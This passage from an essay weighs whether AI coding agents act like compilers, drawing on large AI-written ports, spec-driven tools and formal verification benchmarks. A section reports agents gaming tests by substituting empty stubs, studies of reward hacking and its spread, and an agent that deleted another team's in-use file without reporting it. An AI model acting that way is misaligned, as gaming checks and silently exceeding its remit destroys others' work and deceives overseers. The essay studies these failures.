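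The owner's invoice program began with the prompt "add up last month's unpaid invoices". Later prompts told the agent to use New York time and to count only what remains on part-paid invoices, and then a programmer added a currency conversion by hand. If somebody deletes the code, the first prompt won't bring it back. James Stanley describes the later prompts as a series of patches, with nobody returning to the first one. The code is now the source of truth and the model has served as an assistant in writing it, which may be an excellent way to work but isn't how people use a compiler.

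Grove (2025), in *The New Code*, makes the same comparison but draws a different lesson. Grove likens throwing away the prompts to shredding the source code and carefully keeping the binary, and argues that people should write lasting specifications and keep them. *agent compilers* comes to a similar view from the experience of moving a small tool for checking USB-C cables from a shell command to Go and then to Rust. Some teams keep specifications and regenerate the code from them, which brings their work closer to compiling.

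However, regenerating code can change any choice that the specification leaves open. Suppose there are 40 such choices, and each has a 2% chance of changing when the code is regenerated. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Somebody used to the old sort order might report the new one as a bug, even though both satisfy the specification. Once somebody notices such a choice, the team can write it down or add a test for it. A compiler can also make different choices on each run, as Das notes, and people accept this because the meaning of the source stays the same.

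### Who repairs the translator?

Compilers have bugs too. Csmith, a tool that tests C compilers with random programs, found many in their optimisers. It found none in the optimiser of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but very few people use such compilers. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, argues that people trust ordinary compilers because of the communities that maintain them. When a user reports a bug, a developer can find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test that will fail if the bug returns. Nobody can yet do this with a language model, because no one can tell which of its billions of learned numbers caused a particular mistake.

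Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, adds that a bug is a departure from a specification, so an unexpected translation of an English request isn't a bug that anybody can fix in the ordinary sense. This goes slightly too far, because a program that adds up paid invoices when the request plainly asks for unpaid ones is wrong by any reading. A model's developers can also train it on similar cases, and users can give an agent standing instructions. These measures may make an error much rarer, but they don't give the same assurance as correcting a line of compiler code.

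Trail of Bits describes a case of this kind. The firm's tool Vendetect, which looks for code copied from one project into another, crashed for one developer, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it as a loop. The crash went away, but the tool now produced no output.

The function had been fine. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization, and a Mac treats such names as identical by default. Git, the system that stores the project's history, had reported an error, and Vendetect had passed it on with an alarming list of function calls.

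Compilers also turn some recursive functions into loops to save memory, but only where a rule guarantees the same result. Claude had no such rule, and an empty output satisfies the goal of not crashing. Vendetect's unit tests failed after the change, so running them was enough to reveal the fault. This is one incident from late 2025, and Trail of Bits suggests, by comparing models to junior developers, that a person new to the project might have made the same mistake. The reviewer restored the old function within minutes, but nobody could correct whatever in Claude had led to the wrong diagnosis, as a compiler's developers would fix a bug in the compiler.

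### How much of the dispute is about the word?

Seemann accepts that the answer depends on the definition. If a level of abstraction is anything that lets people do more with less, a language model is one. If it must also let people be precise, English that a model turns into code doesn't qualify. Haldar and Dash mostly use the looser definition, and no experiment could show which definition is right.

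The factual disagreement is over whether people can stop reading the code, and calling a language model a new level of abstraction doesn't settle it. In every row of the table, a coding agent resembles a human contractor more than a compiler. Many customers have bought software from contractors without reading the code. They relied on acceptance tests, contracts and somebody to call when the program broke, and sometimes they still got a bad system.

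People might safely stop reading generated code even if models never become compilers. Whether this is safe would depend on how often an agent picks a program that its user would reject, and on how often the user's checks catch it. Better models can make bad picks less often, but a request for "last month's unpaid invoices" would still have more than one possible meaning.

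## What served as the specification when AI wrote large programs?

AI agents wrote several very large programs between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. For most of these programs, the agents had much more to work from than a request in English. Usually an older program already did the same job, and the agents could read its code or run it.

In four projects, AI wrote large programs, two of them translations of existing software into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar move for the software underneath GitHub's coding agent. The other two projects started from scratch. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports on agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler. According to *Harness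 Engineering*, a summary of OpenAI's account, a team at the company started a product in an empty repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history.

| Project | Size of the result | Time | People | What had settled the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | about 780,000 lines | 11 days | one engineer supervising | the old program and its tests |
| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | mainly one developer, within a team | the old program, still in use, and automated tests |
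| C compiler | 100,000 lines | two weeks | one researcher | test suites, an existing compiler and existing C programs |
| OpenAI's product | about 1,000,000 lines | five months | three engineers, later seven | very little at the start |

### Bun and its million checks

Bun's users had suffered from crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers must write the instructions that free memory, and they can easily forget one or run it twice. Rust's compiler adds most of these instructions and rejects many of the mistakes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thought three engineers would need about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines in Rust by hand, and says the team would never have done that.

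The Zig code already specified nearly everything the new program should do. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the old structure, so the main open question was how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Sumner discussed this with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote a porting guide from the discussion. More agents then traced how long the program needed each piece of data and recorded this in a table for the translators.

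The agents tried the method on three of Bun's 1,448 files before translating the rest. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers worked separately from the translator because Sumner found that the copy of Claude that wrote the code was biased toward accepting it. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

None of the code worked at first. The agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. The Linux suite had over 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner adopted the Rust version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had made sure that the tests were really running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any. At Anthropic's list prices, the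 work up to that point cost around $165,000.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. That is close to how people use a compiler, though Sumner was editing instructions for this one job.

Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Here is one of them, simplified:

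```
assert(add_to_reload_list(file) == expected)          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_to_reload_list(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

In Zig, the program adds the file to the list and then checks the result. Rust removes the whole second line, including the instruction to add the file, from the version users receive. As a result, web pages under development sometimes failed to reload properly, but the version Bun's own developers use for debugging worked.

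Another fault came from a placeholder number an agent left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects went over the new limit. The old code had the right number, but evidently no test came near the limit.

At least one test also failed because the new program was better. The test gave Bun data nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun reported an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it could read the data. The test was meant to check that Bun didn't crash, but it required an error because that was the only safe outcome the old version could produce.

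Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the port. But Anthropic shipped the port in Claude Code in June 2026, and Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in an installed copy. Sumner says that startup got 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the port worked, since it was supposed to change nothing.

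### Replacing Copilot's runtime while people used it

Sumner's agents translated everything at once, whereas GitHub replaced its TypeScript code in stages, through 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they take effect). According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the old and new code ran side by side, connected by an interface that lets JavaScript programs call Rust. The company kept releasing new versions throughout.

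A gradual port like this is easier to check because if a new piece works incorrectly, the fault is probably in that piece, and the developers can compare it with the one it replaced. The drawback is that the specification keeps changing. In a passage quoted by Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, Toub says that the rest of the team "continued to greatly expand" the runtime during the port, so the Rust version had to add features that hadn't existed when the work began.

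InfoQ lists automated tests and human review among the checks. If the 128 pull requests contained all 800,000 lines, they averaged 6,250 lines each, and the project averaged about 11,000 lines per working day. One person could hardly read that much carefully, so the checking probably relied heavily on the tests and the comparison with the old program.

Jovanović (2026) recalls in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in *tokens*, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That figure excludes the wages of everyone involved and what GitHub had already spent on the TypeScript version, the source of most of the decisions.

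Some of what a port has to preserve isn't in the old code. Downie worked on an earlier port of the blogging program DasBlog, which was done by hand. The new version had to accept people's existing passwords, themes and settings, and links to old web addresses had to keep working. An agent given only the source code might produce a very good blogging program that no existing user could log in to.

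Microsoft has advertised a job with the aim of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The essay *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise old government and banking systems in months. The Bun port has since exceeded Microsoft's target pace, at 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 1.5 million a month. The essay's warning still has force for government and banking systems, because many of them have nothing like Bun's tests. Their owners could compare the old and new programs on real records, but would first have to find records that cover the rare cases.

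### A compiler checked against another compiler

Carlini's project, from early 2026, had no old version to translate. Carlini asked for a C compiler in Rust that depended on no outside code, was compatible with the GCC compiler, could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and supported several kinds of processor. The request described some of the design, but not in much detail.

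The specification could be short because it referred to existing work. "GCC-compatible" is a single word, but GCC has been in development since the 1980s, and matching its behavior settles an enormous number of questions. C also has a published standard. The agents had no internet access, so what they knew about C beyond the project's files must have come from the model's training.

Sixteen agents worked for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, while Carlini worked mostly on their tests. Carlini writes that the check on an agent's work had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Carlini gathered compiler test suites and wrote scripts to build well-known C programs, then added tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake.

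The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test, because it either works or doesn't. All the agents ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest:

```
compile most files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler
if the kernel works:
    the fault isn't in the files the new compiler handled
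if it fails:
    give some of those files back to GCC and try again
```

If one file in 1,000 is at fault and each attempt halves the suspects, an agent needs about ten attempts to find it. Different agents could then repair different files. (Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and those took further work.)

The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and built a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, but it was weaker where the tests were less help. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had one agent work on efficient output, but the compiled programs were still slower than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. For one early stage of starting Linux on PCs, the compiler's code took up over 60 kilobytes, where Linux allows 32, and the agents got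 around this by calling GCC.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison quotes him comparing it to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write. Textbooks cover C compilers thoroughly. Newer models would probably do better, and they would have the same C standard and GCC to work from.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

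Sumner's agents once responded to the instruction to get all the parts of Bun to compile by replacing faulty functions with *stubs*, empty stand-ins that compile but do nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the agents had stopped using stubs.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". A program can pass its tests and still be useless, like the `Max` function that always returns 3. An agent that attempts the intended task will seldom write such a program, but one that optimizes only for passing the tests will write whatever is easiest, and a stub is easier to write than a working function.

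The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety testing firm Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The December 2026 results range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

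In one scenario, the agent had to free space in a file store that several teams shared. One agent freed space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The figures are rough because there were so few scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Rates would also differ in a project with other tasks and checks. But the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance, so the same tests can be adequate for one model and nearly worthless for another.

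A low score also says nothing about honest mistakes, such as misreading a request and writing the tests to match.

Agents also respond to what they are told about how work gets accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in the code of an ordinary project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that a team's rules for accepting work are a greater danger than bad examples in its code. The two experiments differ in many ways, so this is only one possible explanation for the different results.

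Testing against an existing program makes some kinds of cheating harder. If the tests are a fixed list of questions and answers, an agent can write code that recognises the questions. Carlini chose files at random, so the agent couldn't prepare for a comparison it hadn't seen. This method can still miss problems that nobody thinks to check for, such as the speed of the compiled programs.

### A product with no earlier version

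A team at OpenAI began in August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code by hand. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code and the team had shipped a product. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody built the same product that way to check.

*Harness Engineering* describes the engineers' job as designing the agents' environment, stating what they wanted, and giving the agents ways to check their work. The engineers didn't write a complete specification first. They averaged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or about 10 a day for three engineers and about 25 for seven, so they could state what they wanted a small piece at a time, after seeing what the previous pieces had produced.

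Decisions still had to be recorded so that the next agent would know about them. OpenAI says the team made documents in the repository the official record. The team first tried one large instruction file, which failed, so it gave the agents "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual". The agents could also start the application, click through it as a user would and read its logs. They found and fixed faults this way, in runs that sometimes lasted over six hours.

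These checks can show that a page loads slowly or that a button does nothing, but not whether the product needed the button. Sumner could count 19 faults in the new Bun because the old Bun showed what should have happened. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake in a new product, people may assume the product is meant to work that way.

OpenAI's case suggests that a large new program doesn't need a large specification in advance, at least when experienced engineers are there every day to correct it. But this was a single project by the company that makes the agent, so it is weak evidence of how well a team of beginners would do.

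### Writing the specification first

*Spec-driven development* is an attempt to give agents a written specification when no earlier program exists. The user and the agent write several documents in turn, each more detailed than the last, and the user can correct each one before the agent goes on. Suppose the firm with the unpaid invoices wants to send reminders:

1. **Requirements.** "When an invoice passes its due date with an amount remaining, the system shall email the customer the next morning."
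2. **Design.** A job runs at 8 a.m. New York time, finds the overdue invoices and records each email in a new column, `reminded_at`.
3. **Tasks.** Add the column, write the query, schedule the job and write a test for a part-paid invoice.
4. **Code.** The agent carries out the tasks one by one.

The owner may notice while reading the first document that customers who dispute an invoice would get reminders too. The owner can change the sentence in a moment then, but will have to apologize to several customers if the mistake is discovered later.

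Kiro, a code editor that Amazon introduced in 2025, follows roughly these steps and keeps the requirements, design and tasks in three files. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of commands for other companies' coding agents, adds a "constitution" at the start, with rules for the whole project such as "every feature needs a test". One of its commands makes the agent ask about gaps in the requirements. The start-up Tessl went further in a trial version of its tools, where each specification corresponded to a file of code with a notice that people shouldn't edit it.

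Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, compared the three in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025) and found that people used the phrase for three different practices. Say the firm decides months later to wait three days before sending a reminder:

| Practice | What the team does about the three days | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification first, then leave it | changes the code | nobody can rebuild the program from the old document |
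| Keep the specification up to date | changes the document and the code | the two drift apart |
| Edit only the specification | changes the sentence and regenerates the code | choices that the document leaves open may change too |

The second practice requires keeping the specification and the code consistent, which was also a problem with CASE diagrams, although an agent can now do much of this tedious work. Böckeler tried the third by generating code several times from one Tessl specification. The results differed, and making the text more specific reduced the differences. Böckeler worried that such tools could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models.

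In the early trials, the documents took a lot of effort to read. Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. Its agent also mistook a description of existing code for a request for new code, and wrote all of that code again.

In *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), Colin Eberhardt of the software consultancy Scott Logic describes trying Spec Kit on a hobby app for recording kart races. Eberhardt's usual method of short prompts and frequent review was about ten times faster, and the Spec Kit version still had a bug. Each trial involved one person doing small jobs with the tools and models of late 2025. Brooker, who defended specifications that people revise as they learn, would probably object that neither trial lasted long enough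 to show the benefit of keeping a specification.

The Bun port suggests that writing a specification is worth the effort when it guides a lot of code. The conversation behind Bun's porting guide took three hours, or less than eight seconds for each of the 1,448 files that agents translated with it. Kiro's 16 criteria, by contrast, were used to fix one bug.

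## Can formal specifications make it unnecessary to read generated code?

Kiro and Spec Kit produce documents in English, which an agent can misread, and the tests that agents write cover only some inputs. *Formal verification* addresses both weaknesses. Somebody writes the specification in logic, where each statement has one meaning. A program called a verifier then accepts the code only if there is a proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. People could then read only the specification, as long as it covers everything they care about.

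### A proof about the largest item in a list

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers, with at least one number in it, and returns the largest. Its specification is two conditions on the result r:

- r is in the list.
- Nothing in the list exceeds r.

The program that always returns 3, which passed a single test in an earlier example, fails here because it returns 3 for the list 5, 8. But a formal specification can also be too weak. If somebody leaves out the condition that r is in the list, a program that finds the largest item and adds 1 meets the specification, since nothing in the list exceeds its result. If somebody leaves out the condition that no item exceeds r, a program that returns the first item of every list meets it. A verifier would accept either program, and the proof would be valid.

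Here is a correct program:

```
r = list[0]
for x in list:
    if x > r:
        r = x
```

The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true at every step of the loop. Here the invariant is that r is in the list and no item examined so far exceeds it. It holds at the start, when r is the first item and the loop hasn't examined anything. Each step preserves it, because r changes only when the loop finds a larger item. At the end the loop has examined the whole list, so both conditions hold.

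Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can often complete the proof once someone supplies the invariant. In Lean, a language for programs and mathematics, authors usually have to write more of the proof themselves, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Two correct programs can differ in how hard they are to prove. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean programs that find the largest item in a list. One deals with the first item and then the rest of the list, and its proof follows the same pattern. The other is shorter and uses a ready-made operation that keeps a running maximum as it moves along the list. Its proof needs an extra statement that covers every possible starting value and has no counterpart in the specification.

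Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving them correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of C.

### Why earlier program synthesis stayed narrow

Researchers have also long tried to derive the program from the specification, which they call *program synthesis*. In the refinement calculus, a programmer replaces a specification with code in small steps, choosing and justifying each one. "Make r the largest item" might become "make r the first item, then compare it with each of the others". A later system, Fiat, automated many steps, but only for kinds of problems where experts had already built a library of steps.

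With Sketch, a system from 2008, the programmer writes most of the program and leaves holes for a search to fill. Suppose somebody wants to multiply x by 10 using only additions and shifts, where `x << n` doubles x n times:

```
(x << ??) + (x << ??)
```

The search finds 3 and 1, because 8x + 2x = 10x. If each hole can hold any number from 0 to 31, two holes allow 1,024 combinations and ten allow about 10¹⁵. Sketch can rule out many combinations at once, but the programmer has to supply enough of the structure to keep the search manageable.

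*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes these systems as sound but restricted to certain mathematical theories, small search spaces or fields with handmade libraries. A language model can propose code and proofs in almost any field. It is less reliable than a systematic search, but its mistakes matter less when a verifier rejects them.

### Djinnlang, a language made of specifications

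In Djinnlang, people write only specifications. The function that finds the largest item takes five lines, most of which are the conditions above. Each line states a fact about the input and the output. The lines don't run in order, though the text looks like an ordinary program.

Djinnlang accepts a function only if its specification permits exactly one output for each input. Write pre(x) for the requirements on the input x, and q(x, o) for the statement that output o meets all the conditions. The model has to prove that any two permitted outputs are equal,

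∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂,

and that a permitted output exists,

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o).

(∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "implies".)

For the largest item, suppose o₁ and o₂ both meet the conditions. Since o₁ is in the list, it can't exceed o₂, and for the same reason o₂ can't exceed o₁, so they are equal. Without the condition that the result is in the list, the specification would allow 3, 4 and 1,000 as results for the list 3, 1, 2, and the proof of equality would fail. If the specification allowed empty lists, the proof of existence would fail, because no number is in an empty list.

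This rule prevents regenerated code from changing the program's output, which can happen when the specification is an English document. Two models can write very different programs from the same Djinnlang specification, but both programs have to produce the same output.

A specification becomes a program in five steps:

1. The programmer writes the specification.
2. A translator that follows fixed rules turns it into definitions in Dafny, with empty slots for the code and for each proof.
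3. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, fills the slots.
4. A checking command translates the specification again, in case the agent altered the first translation. It rejects instructions that would make Dafny accept a claim without proof, then runs the Dafny verifier. If anything fails, the agent reads the error messages and tries again.
5. Dafny compiles the accepted code.

Some tasks are much easier to specify formally than to program. A specification for sorting requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. To turn text into a number, a Djinnlang programmer can ask for the number that prints as that text, reusing the specification for printing.

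Henniger and colleagues also recommend repetition, which programmers usually try to avoid. Their specification for printing a number calculates each digit as the remainder after division by 10, and also requires every character to be between 0 and 9. If somebody types 100 instead of 10, the formula gives 57 as a single digit when the number is 57. This contradicts the second requirement, so the proof of existence fails.

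### Were the specifications shorter than the code?

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each implement three specifications: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor based on the LZ77 method, and an interpreter for a small programming language. The specifications produced a total of 256 *obligations*, the slots for code and proofs that the model has to fill. Both models met all of them.

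GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost about $47 at list prices, including one round of optimisation, although the costs of the stages listed in the paper add up to about $40. Claude Fable 5.1 took about 21 hours and cost $1,026. The two costs aren't directly comparable because the logs for GPT-6 Astra are missing one category of charges.

| Program | Lines of specification | GPT-6 Astra's first code | Claude Fable 5.1's first code |
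|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 303 |
| LZ77 compressor | 81 | 72 | 448 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 187 | 257 |
| Total | 317 | 335 | 1,008 |

The specifications were about a third as long as Claude's code but about as long as GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra's compressor was nine lines shorter than its specification. After optimisation, the code grew to 766 lines for GPT-6 Astra and 2,433 for Claude, while the specifications stayed the same.

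In a larger example, the researchers specified Djinnlang's own compiler in Djinnlang. They wrote 4,088 lines of specification, and GPT-6 Astra produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. The specification was only 13% shorter than the code, which is close to what Gonzalez would predict, but the researchers didn't aim for brevity and repeated themselves on purpose.

These results don't show that formal specifications are generally much shorter than programs. The benefit is that people have less to write and check. Nobody has to read the 31,823 lines of proof, because Dafny checks them. At list prices the compiler would have cost about $1,950, or 41 cents per line of code, whereas seL4 took half a person-day per line. An operating system's core is harder to prove correct than a compiler like this one, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

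The attempt to prove the compiler correct also revealed four mistakes in drafts of its specification. A language model wrote the specifications of the three smaller programs, and the researchers checked them carefully. Their work on those programs was mostly reading, so they had 317 lines to read instead of up to 2,433.

### What stayed unspecified

Djinnlang specifications determine a program's output but not its speed. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8. GPT-6 Astra's first version hadn't finished after 15 minutes.

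Dafny proved that GPT-6 Astra's first compressor always finishes with the right output. The program still crashed on all three large files used to time it, because it ran out of the memory reserved for function calls. The proof assumes unlimited memory, so a proved program can fail on a real machine.

Claude's versions suggest that programs derived from specifications needn't be as inefficient as Parnas expected, at least when a model spends hours improving them. GPT-6 Astra spent far less time, and Henniger and colleagues don't know whether it would have caught up if it had spent as long.

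Requiring a proof may even favour slow code. Li and colleagues give the example of finding a value in a sorted list. Binary search looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the value, and repeats. It needs about 20 steps to search a million items, while a search from the front may need a million. Both meet a specification that mentions only the result, but the slower search is much easier to prove correct.

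Like most languages, Djinnlang can't rule out timing leaks. A program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one gives the same yes or no as a program that always checks every character. Djinnlang would accept either program, although the first one's running time shows how many of the opening characters are right.

The language also cannot describe *concurrency*, when several parts of a program run at once and use the same data. Say a customer owes $600 and two payments of $100 arrive together. Two copies of a program might both read $600, subtract $100 and store $500, so one payment is lost even though each copy subtracted correctly. Other specification languages, such as TLA+, can describe how the steps may interleave. Combining that with Djinnlang's requirement of a single output is an open problem, because the order of events can legitimately change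 a result.

However, Djinnlang makes people make choices that may not matter to them. Some Sudoku puzzles have several solutions, and a user might be happy with any of them. The specification must define a single answer, so it requires the solution that comes first in numerical order, and the model has to prove that no earlier one exists. Henniger and colleagues mention the wording of error messages as another detail that a later version might leave to the model.

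### How well models prove programs correct

Djinnlang's developers chose the programs for their own test. Larger sets of tasks show how quickly models have improved. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and, for most tasks, five attempts to write both code and proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

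The differences between the tasks in each language don't seem to explain the gap. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and success rates still fell from 40.3% in Dafny to 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

In May 2026, models were still worst at proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions, with one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description for 98% of the problems and a correct formal specification for 57%. When given both the code and the specification, it proved that the code met the specification for 14%. It did all three for only 7%.

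Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for the whole benchmark. The researchers translated the benchmark's specifications and code into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

This is strong evidence even though the researchers work for the company that built the verifier, because Lean's kernel checked the proofs. The result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 14%, because the agents could revise a proof up to 40 times using Lean's error messages. Opus 5.5 also tried the benchmark's original task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten, so much of the gain came from letting the model correct itself. *Eureka* (2026) also suggests that revision helps. On a different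 set of 189 Lean tasks, agents that revised their work proved at least 84.7%, while general-purpose models without feedback proved at most 19.6% in 128 tries.

These tasks are mostly single functions, and the models received a finished specification. Serbanuta and colleagues don't know how well their results will apply to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch. Li and colleagues came closer to ordinary software by drawing tasks from 108 real libraries. One task requires that reading a program's setting returns the value most recently stored there.

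In February 2026, de Moura pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI could write a C compiler but not yet prove it correct. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that by November, coding agents had ported CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, to Lean in six weeks. Like the agents that ported Bun, they had an existing program to follow, but they also had its proofs.

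### Bugs in proved programs

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug Trail of Bits found in Lean that made it accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. Anthropic had just published a 13-million-line Lean proof of the same theorem. A later version of Lean fixes the bug. Such bugs are a much smaller risk than bugs in ordinary code, because everyone who uses a verifier relies on the same small core and has a reason to test it.

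Mistakes outside the proof are more common. An AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The blogger kirancodes then ran the program on many unusual inputs and found two bugs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). One was in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumes is correct. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out.

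In de Moura's statement of the theorem, compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller. The zlib format lets programs store data uncompressed, so a program that never compressed anything could satisfy the theorem. The Djinnlang compressor's specification does require the shortest possible encoding in its format.

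### Does the specification say what people wanted?

A proof can't show that the specification itself is right. The firm's owner might want the total for invoices issued last month, while an agent writes a formal specification that selects invoices by due date. Djinnlang would accept this specification because it still permits exactly one total. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because nothing else records what the user wanted.

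Machines can find some faults in specifications, particularly in those that permit too much. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 functions that Dafny had verified. It calls a specification weak if two programs can meet it and return different results for the same input, which Djinnlang forbids. One function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification was labelled "strong" but required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

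Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak. That share exaggerates the problem, because the larger of the two collections included weak specifications on purpose. But 70% of the single-function files labeled "strong" in that collection were weak too. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since a function that finds a value in a list may be allowed to return any matching position. Incomplete specifications can also be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

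Experts make these mistakes as well. Xie and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, then tested the specifications on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that were incomplete. One specification, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a value, accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents audit a benchmark's 161 human-written Lean specifications. The audit found 80 to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Fifteen of the 80 used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The same mistake would turn "if an invoice is overdue, send a reminder" into "every invoice is overdue, and send a reminder". No program can make every invoice overdue, so an agent that tries to prove a program correct against that specification will notice the problem.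 But proof attempts exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 faulty specifications.

For another 13 problems, the English description could reasonably be read in a second way that didn't match the official specification. Stronger provers don't help with those. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes that a model write the specification separately in two formal languages, and that it be accepted only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch slips like the "and" above, but the model may choose the due date both times.

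Asking the user about examples is more direct. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For a program that finds the items two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used the tool.

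For the invoice program, a good question would be whether to count invoice C, which the firm issued in October and was due in November. The owner can answer that without knowing any logic. But TiCoder would ask it only if the candidate programs treated C differently, so it wouldn't ask if they all used the due date.

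## Does generated code show that a language or framework lacks something?

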